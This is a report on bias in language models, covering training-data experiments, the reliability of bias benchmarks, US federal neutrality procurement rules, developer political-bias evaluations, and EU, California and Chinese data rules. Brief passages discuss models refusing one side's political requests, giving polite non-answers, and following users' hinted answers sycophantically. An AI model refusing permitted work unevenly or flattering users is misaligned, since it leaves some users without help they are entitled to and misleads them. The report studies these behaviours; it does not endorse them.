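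The researchers trained the model from scratch on several versions of the corpus. They measured bias as the average score on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which both test whether a model prefers stereotyped wording. They measured language ability with tests of grammar and basic knowledge.

| Change to the corpus | Bias score | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped copies of sentences | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then nearly normal |
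| Duplicate as many random sentences | Slightly lower | Similar loss |
| Delete toxic and hateful sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller fall | Similar loss |
| Have a language model rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Have a language model randomly change people's race and gender | Lower than with gender swaps | Slightly better |

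The versions with random duplicates and random deletions are the most valuable part of the design. Models with better language ability tend to score higher on these bias tests, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models of this kind and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. Any change that makes a model learn less might therefore lower its bias score too. The random changes caused a similar loss of ability without the same fall in bias, so Trhlik and colleagues could attribute much of the fall in the other versions to the swaps and the removal of toxic text. They repeated the training on swapped text with four random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and got much the same result.

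Deleting toxic sentences worked better than rewriting them, whereas Luo and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned models to decline unanswerable questions. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have added its own biases. Deletion may also have more effect in pretraining from scratch than in fine-tuning because the model has no earlier behavior for rewritten examples to counteract.

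These results are less certain to apply to larger models. The small model and BERT responded very similarly to six debiasing methods, with a correlation of 0.98, but the researchers applied those methods to models that had already been trained. This type of correlation also tends to be high when there are few cases, because it is calculated from the combination of bias and ability that matches best. The small models are also too weak to be tested on realistic tasks, such as answering users' questions.

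Evidence from larger models comes from comparing existing ones. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 versions of the image-text model CLIP, trained on 26 datasets. It tested whether each model associated some groups more closely than others with pleasant words and pictures. The dataset predicted the results better than anything else about the model, and the network's design made little difference.

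Datasets that developers had filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce more biased models, especially when a neural network had done the filtering. This is consistent with OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 2, where filtering out violent and sexual images made the model more likely to depict CEOs as men. But nobody had varied the datasets one feature at a time, so something else about them could explain the difference. The tests also include harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, so a higher average score may partly show that a model has learned more about what people like.

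### Whether some toxic text helps later correction

Even if deleting toxic text makes a pretrained model less biased, two studies from 2025 give developers reasons to hesitate before deleting as much as possible. However, both studies measure toxic or harmful output rather than differences between groups.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4, the filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25% of the data. The researchers trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making it less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal signals away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

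They expected steering to work better in a model that had seen more toxic text. A network has to represent more concepts than it has room for, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

where v is the direction for a concept, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. If toxicity is highly entangled with some harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs the harmless concept. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it.

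The table compares the models trained with no 4chan posts and with 10%. The researchers gave them the beginnings of texts about 13 demographic groups, and the toxicity classifier Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
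| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some toxic data did worse than the clean model without correction, but better with any of the corrections. Strong steering is not a realistic choice for the model trained on toxic data because it made that model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so weak steering is the better comparison. Weak steering gave that model a lower toxicity score than strong steering gave the clean model, and did less damage to its predictions.

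Steering worked best with about ten per cent toxic posts, and the results got worse again above that. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models. The experiment also did not test adding the same amount of harmless text, such as posts from a polite forum, so it does not fully establish that the toxicity of the posts helped. A pretrained model would also be more toxic if a developer released it without correcting it.

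In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights and gave them all safety training, after which the models refused nearly every harmful request. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, the one pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the text that a classifier rated safest complied with 43.8%.

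Adding text worked better than restricting it. When the researchers included unsafe passages that a language model had rewritten with context and explanation, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why some requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. Another possible explanation is that the safest text is a smaller and less varied collection, so a model trained on an equally small random sample might have done just as badly.

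These results are consistent with the BabyLM study. Trhlik and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, and at that stage the models of Li and colleagues were also less toxic if they had seen no toxic posts. The models that had seen some toxic posts became the less toxic ones only after correction. Tice and colleagues likewise found, in their experiments on text about AI, that once they had added good examples, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. The best amount of filtering therefore depends on what the developer does after pretraining. Nobody has yet tested whether training on toxic text makes it easier to correct differences in how a model treats groups.

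### Why data bias and model bias come apart

Researchers knew before the Fraunhofer experiment that reducing bias at one stage may have little effect at the next. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported that debiasing a language model could reduce bias in classifiers later built from it, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. But according to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a 2021 study compared bias inside hundreds of models with bias in their applications and found no correlation that held from one setting to another.

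Steed (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that debiasing a model before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifier. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the discrimination better, but changing how often words appeared together in that data did not help either if the model had been pretrained. However, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* found that a pretrained model's gender bias does carry over when people adapt the model by writing instructions. This makes sense, because instructions do not change the pretrained weights.

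One explanation for these results is that models retain what they learned in pretraining even after fine-tuning. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned on 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion in pretraining, or about 800,000 times as many.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether a model's biases depend more on its pretraining or its fine-tuning data by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo and T5. The researchers trained all four combinations of model and data, each with three random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment such as stereotyping and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design,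 so the experiment doesn't show that the pretraining data alone was responsible. A similar comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the main finding.

Models also learn from indirect evidence, so bias is hard to remove by deleting sentences about a group. The obituaries that strengthened gender stereotypes in the New York Times experiment are one example. In a more extreme case, Cho and colleagues filtered out every reference to a group that they could detect, then looked for biases that models could still pick up from the remaining text.

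Post-training can change a model's behaviour so much that testing the pretrained model reveals little about the finished one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied biases triggered by hints in the prompt, such as agreeing with an answer the user suggests. Pretrained models almost never followed the hints. Post-training strengthened the internal signal behind following hints three- to fivefold.

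This is compatible with the finding that pretraining matters most. Pretraining may largely determine which biases a model is prone to, while post-training makes those biases appear. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on a test of whether they judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. After each was fine-tuned on its own data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32 on valid arguments.

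### How far bias tests can be trusted

Some of the gap between data bias and model bias may come from the tests. *Lost in Translation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that many items in popular tests do not clearly express a stereotype, that different measures give conflicting results for the same model, and that small wording changes can reverse a conclusion. The tests it calls fragile include CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ.

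In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared the rankings. If two tests measure the same thing, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed in this way, but for tests of bias the correlations were often close to zero or negative.

The format of a test affected a model's rank more than the group the test was about. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions matched its rank on BBQ's race questions better than its rank on another test's gender questions. This is hard to explain if both tests' gender questions measure a general gender bias. Desai and colleagues point out that bias may consist of several unrelated things, so weak correlations don't prove the tests are badly made.

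Some bias tests appear to measure reasoning ability instead of bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet companies often publish it as their only bias result for a new model. Görge and colleagues used BBQ's separate bias score, so this criticism does not apply directly to their experiment.

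*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found only a limited correlation between scores on RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs in one setting, although the two tests have a similar format. This was partly because the scores varied so little. A developer who runs several such benchmarks on a model trained on edited data will probably see improvement on some of them by chance, and can easily report only those.

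### Which results isolate the effect of the data

A study can isolate the effect of an edit by training two models from the same starting point, one on the original data and one on the edited data, with everything else the same. The study needs several runs of each to tell the effect from chance. Training another model on data with random edits of the same size shows whether the content of the edit mattered. If the model will be post-trained before use, both models should receive the same post-training before the test. Görge and colleagues recommend that fine-tuning studies always compare at least the pretrained model, the model fine-tuned on the original data, and the model fine-tuned on the edited data.

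| Experiment | Data edited | Trained on original data too | Control for amount of text | Runs per version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Görge and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | 1 | Gender bias |
| Trhlik and colleagues, swaps | Pretraining | Yes | Yes | 4 with swaps | Stereotyped wording |
| Trhlik and colleagues, toxic text deleted | Pretraining | Yes | Yes | 1 | Stereotyped wording |
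| Li and colleagues | Pretraining | Yes | No | 2 | Toxicity |

The BabyLM experiment with swapped sentences comes closest to this standard for a language model. It is good evidence that editing pretraining data can reduce a model's preference for stereotyped wording, at least in small models and on two tests with known faults. The influence experiments on newspaper articles also had repeated runs and random controls, but they tested only word embeddings. D3M's gains were in image and sentence classifiers.

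The occupation results from the Fraunhofer experiment are weaker evidence because the researchers trained each version only once, but the same shift appeared in three different models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment's results on the standard tests also have the right baseline, and they show no consistent benefit.

None of these experiments pretrains one modern language model on edited data and another on the unedited data, gives both the same post-training, and then compares how they treat different groups. Cost is no longer a good reason to leave this untested, at least for small models, because each of Li and colleagues' billion-weight models took less than 12 hours to pretrain on 16 chips.

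## Rules that require neutral outputs

An output neutrality rule sets conditions on what a model writes, so a customer can impose one even if they cannot see or change the model's training data. The rule may require nonpartisan answers, for instance, but it leaves the method to the developer. The US government adopted a prominent rule of this kind in 2025 for the language models its agencies buy.

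### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

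The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" matters. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every corpus they examined. A developer whose model leans left after training on such text probably did not intend that leaning. The model might still break the more general requirement to be neutral, but the order leaves this unclear.

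The exception for judgments that users can find out about is also broad. The order lets vendors meet this part of the rule by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A developer could therefore keep a contested judgment and publish it.

The White House gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House blames the first case on training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, so its complaint in that case is about a developer's correction rather than skew in ordinary web text. Two of the examples involve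 pictures, but the order's binding terms cover only models that write text.

### What memo M-26-04 adds

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set them out on 11 December 2025. This memo, M-26-04, repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". When an agency invites bids for a language model, it must request four things from the vendor:

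- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary that often covers the training process, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

An agency may ask for more information if it needs it, for example because the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another country's regulations. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

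The memo treats training as something for vendors to describe. Agencies may ask about pretraining and post-training steps that affect how factual the outputs are, but they don't have to. A data card counts towards the minimum, but a vendor can supply a model card instead, and Vought notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. An agency that builds its own model must document how the model was trained, but the memo doesn't prescribe what any training corpus should contain or leave out.

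Contracts must make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. One slanted answer is therefore not enough to end a contract. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses a contract this way also pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violating outputs. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

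National security systems are exempt, as are models under free, open-source licences and any AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information.

### How agencies have applied it

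Agencies have turned the same two principles into quite different contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, signed a new internal AI policy on the day of the deadline. The policy cites M-26-04 and requires the agency to be prepared to stop using systems that do not comply (GSA, 2026).

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting staff, sets much stricter terms than the memo's minimum. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor has to test for systematic bias, using pairs of opposing prompts where feasible, and confirm every year that the model still complies. If the department finds a material and systematic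 bias, the contractor has to fix it at no extra cost. The department can withhold payment if the contractor doesn't fix it in time.

The clause also covers slightly more of the training process than the memo does. Contractors warrant that they used reasonable methods, including "curated data sources", to promote factual outputs, and they must give notice before changing training data in a way that is likely to affect neutrality. They have to describe the data only where its characteristics are "reasonably knowable". The letter does not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

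GSA moved in the other direction when it wrote a clause for its own AI contracts. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* describes a June 2026 draft that required contractors to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" in line with the unbiased AI principles. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

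The final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. They must report within seven days any material change that makes outputs noticeably more biased. GSA also capped what a contractor pays for removing a model at 25% of the affected order.

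In return, the government kept the power to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

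The Pentagon published its version of the AI procurement guidance on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one for choosing which documents to request, one for inviting bids and one for the contract. Each part of the department must comply with the White House's directives but can adapt the language to the risk of what it is buying.

A company that sells one model to all three agencies must therefore make reasonable efforts for GSA, guarantee neutral default behaviour for the Department of Energy, and accept whatever terms a military office writes into its contract.

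### Testing with paired prompts

Enforcing these rules requires a way to measure neutrality. The most common method is to give a model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as "Write an essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise" and "Write an essay arguing that it should not". A person or another model then compares the answers. If the first essay is detailed and confident, and the second is short and full of warnings, the model fails the test on that pair.

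Anthropic has reported political bias tests for its Claude models since February 2025, and that November it published an automated version with thousands of prompts. The prompts in its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* combine political topics with common kinds of user request, and a language model grades the answers.

According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the evaluation measures how well a chatbot presents and engages with opposing views, and how often it refuses to answer. Refusals need a separate count because a model that refuses every political request treats both sides alike but is useless. The overall refusal rate can also hide uneven treatment. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of prompts, each with one conservative and one liberal request, and a model refuses 20 of the conservative requests but none of the liberal ones. Its overall refusal rate is only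 10%, but it has treated at least a fifth of the pairs unevenly.

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that Anthropic's two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, against 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its competitors.

Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model to grade it, which could bias the results. To check for this, the company had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's stricter standard seems right, since a user who requests an essay and gets only a polite acknowledgement is served worse than the user on the other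 side. But Llama 4's low score depends partly on which model grades it.

### Testing against a reference answer

A month earlier, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which begins with the statement that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company compared each answer with a reference answer that followed OpenAI's own written standard for objectivity, rather than comparing two answers with each other. According to AiNews, about a fifth of the prompts asked for opinions or interpretations, and the largest topics were government and institutions (20.8%) and culture and identity (16.8%).

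The grading covers five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it with emotional language, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several are warranted, and refusing to discuss the subject. MediaPost reports that dismissive answers and refusals were rare, and that bias usually took one of the other three forms. GPT-5 did better than the earlier models GPT-4o and o3. AiNews puts the reduction in political bias at 30%, which does not show how much bias remained.

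Each design misses something the other can detect. If a model always describes immigration in one party's vocabulary, its answers to two opposing prompts may look equally good, and it will pass a paired test. Comparing its answers with a reference answer can reveal the slant, but only if the reference is neutral, and in OpenAI's test the developer decided what neutral meant.

The scores are also not comparable. Anthropic's 94% measures even-handedness, while xAI's figure for Grok 4.5 is a failure rate on a different set of questions. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures date from late 2025, and both companies have since replaced the models they tested.

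Ordinary users can also judge whether a model is neutral. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hall suggests that companies could measure such perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. An advantage of this approach is that the developer does not define neutrality. But users can perceive an accurate answer as slanted because they dislike it, so a developer who followed their ratings too closely would end up with answers that are popular but may not be true.

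### Meeting the rule without changing the corpus

Developers can satisfy a contract that requires neutral outputs in several ways. The quickest is to change the system prompt, while retraining the model on a politically balanced corpus would be expensive. In the Stanford research, a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. New instructions probably explain Grok's shift to the right in July 2025. Anthropic also uses a system prompt to encourage even-handedness, and has said that it can make a "substantial difference".

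A system prompt is easy to disclose, which suits the executive order, but it is also easy to alter. Many agencies buy a model through a reseller or as part of another company's product, and the seller may add its own instructions or fine-tune the model. This is presumably why M-26-04 allows agencies to ask what a vendor has changed. An agency that tests the original model learns little about a version with different instructions.

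Post-training changes the model and leaves the pretraining corpus as it was. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers closer to a chosen set of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This training requires new examples, but far fewer than pretraining does.

Guardrails are less suitable. A classifier can block an answer that endorses a candidate, but political slant often depends on which facts an answer includes and in what order, and blocking cannot supply a missing argument. Blocking political answers widely would also raise the refusal rate. Stranisci and colleagues found that guardrails can treat groups unevenly, so a filter meant to keep a model neutral could easily make it less neutral.

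The memo lists some milder tools, such as features that make a model cite its sources. These let users check for a slant but do not remove it.

### The case for neutrality rules

The White House argues that ideological agendas make a model's output less accurate, and that the government should not pay for inaccurate tools. It presents the neutrality requirement as a purchasing decision, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. An agency may set requirements for its own software, and a benefits office that uses a chatbot to answer the public has good reason to want one that does not promote a political party.

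Developers have their own reasons to want neutral outputs. OpenAI says that people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. Some critics of the federal rules also support testing models for bias. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias". She objected that GSA put bias in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", a term that could mean very different things to different people.

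### Objections and replies

McSherry's point about vague terms is the most common objection. In August 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups urged GSA to drop the unbiased AI principles. They argued that nobody had explained how a developer should implement or measure concepts such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity". Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with its own test, writing that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

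The vagueness can be defended convincingly as deliberate only if the developer chooses the test. The executive order tells OMB to avoid over-prescription and let vendors comply in different ways, and a detailed federal definition of neutrality might be worse. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic also show that developers can give the word a workable meaning. But GSA's clause lets the government run its own tests, and the Department of Energy's lets it define the set of questions. A model could therefore pass every test its developer has published and fail a new one written by an official.

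The two principles can also conflict. Read literally, the Department of Energy's ban on disfavouring "any" viewpoint would protect the view that vaccines cause autism, which a truthful model has to contradict. A sensible tester would leave out such questions and use only topics on which both sides have a reasonable case. Choosing those topics is itself a political judgment, and the rules do not specify who should make it.

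This is harder with the subjects the executive order names. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model about the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which a health program gave too little extra help to Black patients. An accurate answer has to describe a racial disparity with causes in the health system. The truth-seeking principle protects this answer, but someone who dislikes it could call it ideological. M-26-04 is more even-handed because it omits DEI, but the order remains in force, and the Pentagon says its guidance directly supports the order.

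Another objection is that the government could use its contracts to influence model outputs for all users. EPIC and its partners warn that developers may change their models to suit the political aims of the administration in power, because losing a contract is expensive. Most developers sell much the same model to agencies and to the public, so a change for one customer could reach all of them. Defenders can answer that a vendor may write a separate system prompt for government use and leave the public product unchanged.

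There is little evidence yet on how much pressure developers feel. Anthropic was publishing political bias results five months before the order, so it did not need a federal rule to start. But Fortune noted that the company promoted its neutrality in November 2025 as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", and a company hoping for government contracts would have reason to do that.

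GSA's revisions answered some of the criticism. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the near-disappearance of the principles with "Hallelujah" and told Will that it reflected how unworkable they were, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of EPIC's partners, thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, but said an official could still use the remaining language about accuracy and objectivity to coerce a vendor.

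## How changing the data differs from regulating outputs

Governments regulate training data as well as outputs. The European Union will require developers of certain systems to check their datasets for bias and correct it. The EU and California also make developers publish summaries of their training data, and Chinese standards restrict the sources developers may collect text from.

### What Article 10 requires

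Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The current text (European Commission, *Article 10*) requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

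The datasets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Auditors can therefore compare the groups in the data with the people on whom customers will use the system. Software for a hospital in northern Finland needs data that resemble the patients there, whose ethnic groups may be far from equal in size. Developers must also state what their data are supposed to measure. The American health program that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness might have failed this requirement.

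Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups and prescribes no method. This is a particular problem for developers who work with text, because standards and codes of practice lack concrete guidance on finding and correcting textual bias, according to Görge and colleagues.

An auditor who looks for racial bias needs to know or estimate people's race, but EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. A new Article 4a makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Developers may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must secure it, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The exception also covers AI systems and models that are not high-risk, but it does not oblige their developers to look for bias.

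Article 4a already applies, but Article 10 does not. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. It will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after those dates. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to private employers for years without meeting Article 10, though discrimination law would still apply.

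### Training data summaries in the EU and California

The AI Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, anyone who releases a new one in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, up to the top 10% of all domains. They also report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. xAI's figure for Grok 4.5, more than 10 trillion, matches the top range.

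The Commission wants the summaries to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination, but the form is poorly suited to this. Developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources, and they describe the dataset's overall demographic make-up only where the information is readily available, relevant and practical to give. They must explain in general terms how they removed illegal content, but not how they selected the rest. The list of domains is more useful because an outsider could count the left-leaning and right-leaning news sites on it, though not the documents that came from each.

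*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five of these summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Developers have had more reason to comply since August 2026, when the EU gained the power to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

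The State of California's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets with twelve items, including the sources, the number of data points and whether the data contains personal information. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis of a draft, lists identifying bias as one reason for the law. That draft required developers to describe any cleaning of the data, but the final text requires them to state only whether they cleaned it and for what purpose. A company that had deleted a quarter of all pages about lesbians by filtering with a word list could comply by writing that it had filtered the data for safety.

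The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. The first disclosures were vague as well. According to Goodwin (2026), another law firm, OpenAI and Anthropic named no specific datasets, only categories such as public information and synthetic data. Statements by Google and Mistral, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, also list categories.

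xAI is challenging even this much disclosure, arguing that the California law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. LawAI, a legal research group, expects the appeal to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

### What disclosure leaves hidden

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detailed summaries would not necessarily make developers accountable. A list of sources does not explain why a developer chose them or how anyone could challenge the choice. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run programs that collect web pages, but the public does not know how these programs find pages or which ones they collect first. Such choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites run by institutions. Documentation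 written afterwards also tends to make improvised decisions look like an orderly plan.

Orr is right that the reasons matter, but he may underrate plain detail. Dodge and colleagues did not need the developers' reasons to measure how unevenly C4's word list filtered out different dialects. A summary that gave each filter's removal rate by dialect or group would reveal more about bias than any of the twelve items in California's law.

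### China's rules on sources

China's national standard for generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025. A draft of it, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required developers to assess each source before collecting data from it, and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the information was "illegal and unhealthy". If 60 of a forum's 1,000 posts were in that category, a developer would have to reject the whole forum, including the other 940 posts.

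The final version has more detail on keeping out personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works. It is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, according to the translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

These rules also serve political control. CSET's translation of a draft standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A corpus that met such a standard could be more one-sided than the web pages it came from.

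### The approaches compared

The table compares changes to training data, whether voluntary or required by law, with rules about what a model may produce.

| | Changing the data | Regulating outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The dataset, and the model once the developer trains it on the new version | The model's answers, by any method the developer chooses |
| Who can check | People with access to the data | Anyone who can use the model |
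| Prompts and uses affected | Potentially all, though unevenly | Those that the rule covers, and reliably only those that someone tests |
| Cost | Moderate in fine-tuning, very high if it requires new pretraining | Very low for new instructions, higher for post-training |
| Reversing a mistake | Requires more training | Takes minutes if the developer changed only the instructions |
| Evidence of success | A comparison of models trained on the original and the edited data | Results on new prompts that resemble real use |
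| Whose judgement decides | Whoever chooses the groups, the reference and the filters | Whoever writes the rule, the prompts and the grading standard |

The strongest practical argument for output rules is that they are easy to check. Without seeing any of OpenAI's data, researchers could show that ChatGPT made women younger than men in the résumés it wrote. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, developers will have to document their work for the authorities, but a rejected job applicant will not be able to inspect the dataset.

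An instruction is easy to reverse, so a developer can quickly fix a bad one, but a reseller can remove a good one just as quickly. A change made in pretraining lasts longer, even if it was a mistake.

Output rules can also exclude whole types of software. The US rule in memo M-26-04 applies to models that produce "natural-language responses to user prompts". A conventional program that only gives each job applicant a numerical score is outside that definition, but Article 10 will cover it if employers use it to choose staff.

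### A model that assumes nurses are women

Suppose a corpus refers to a nurse as "she" in 90,000 sentences and as "he" in 10,000. A developer could make the shares equal by changing "she" to "he" in 40,000 sentences. A model that learned these proportions exactly would choose "he" and "she" equally often after "The nurse said that". The correction could also carry over to stories and translations, because the developer has changed what the model learned about nurses in general.

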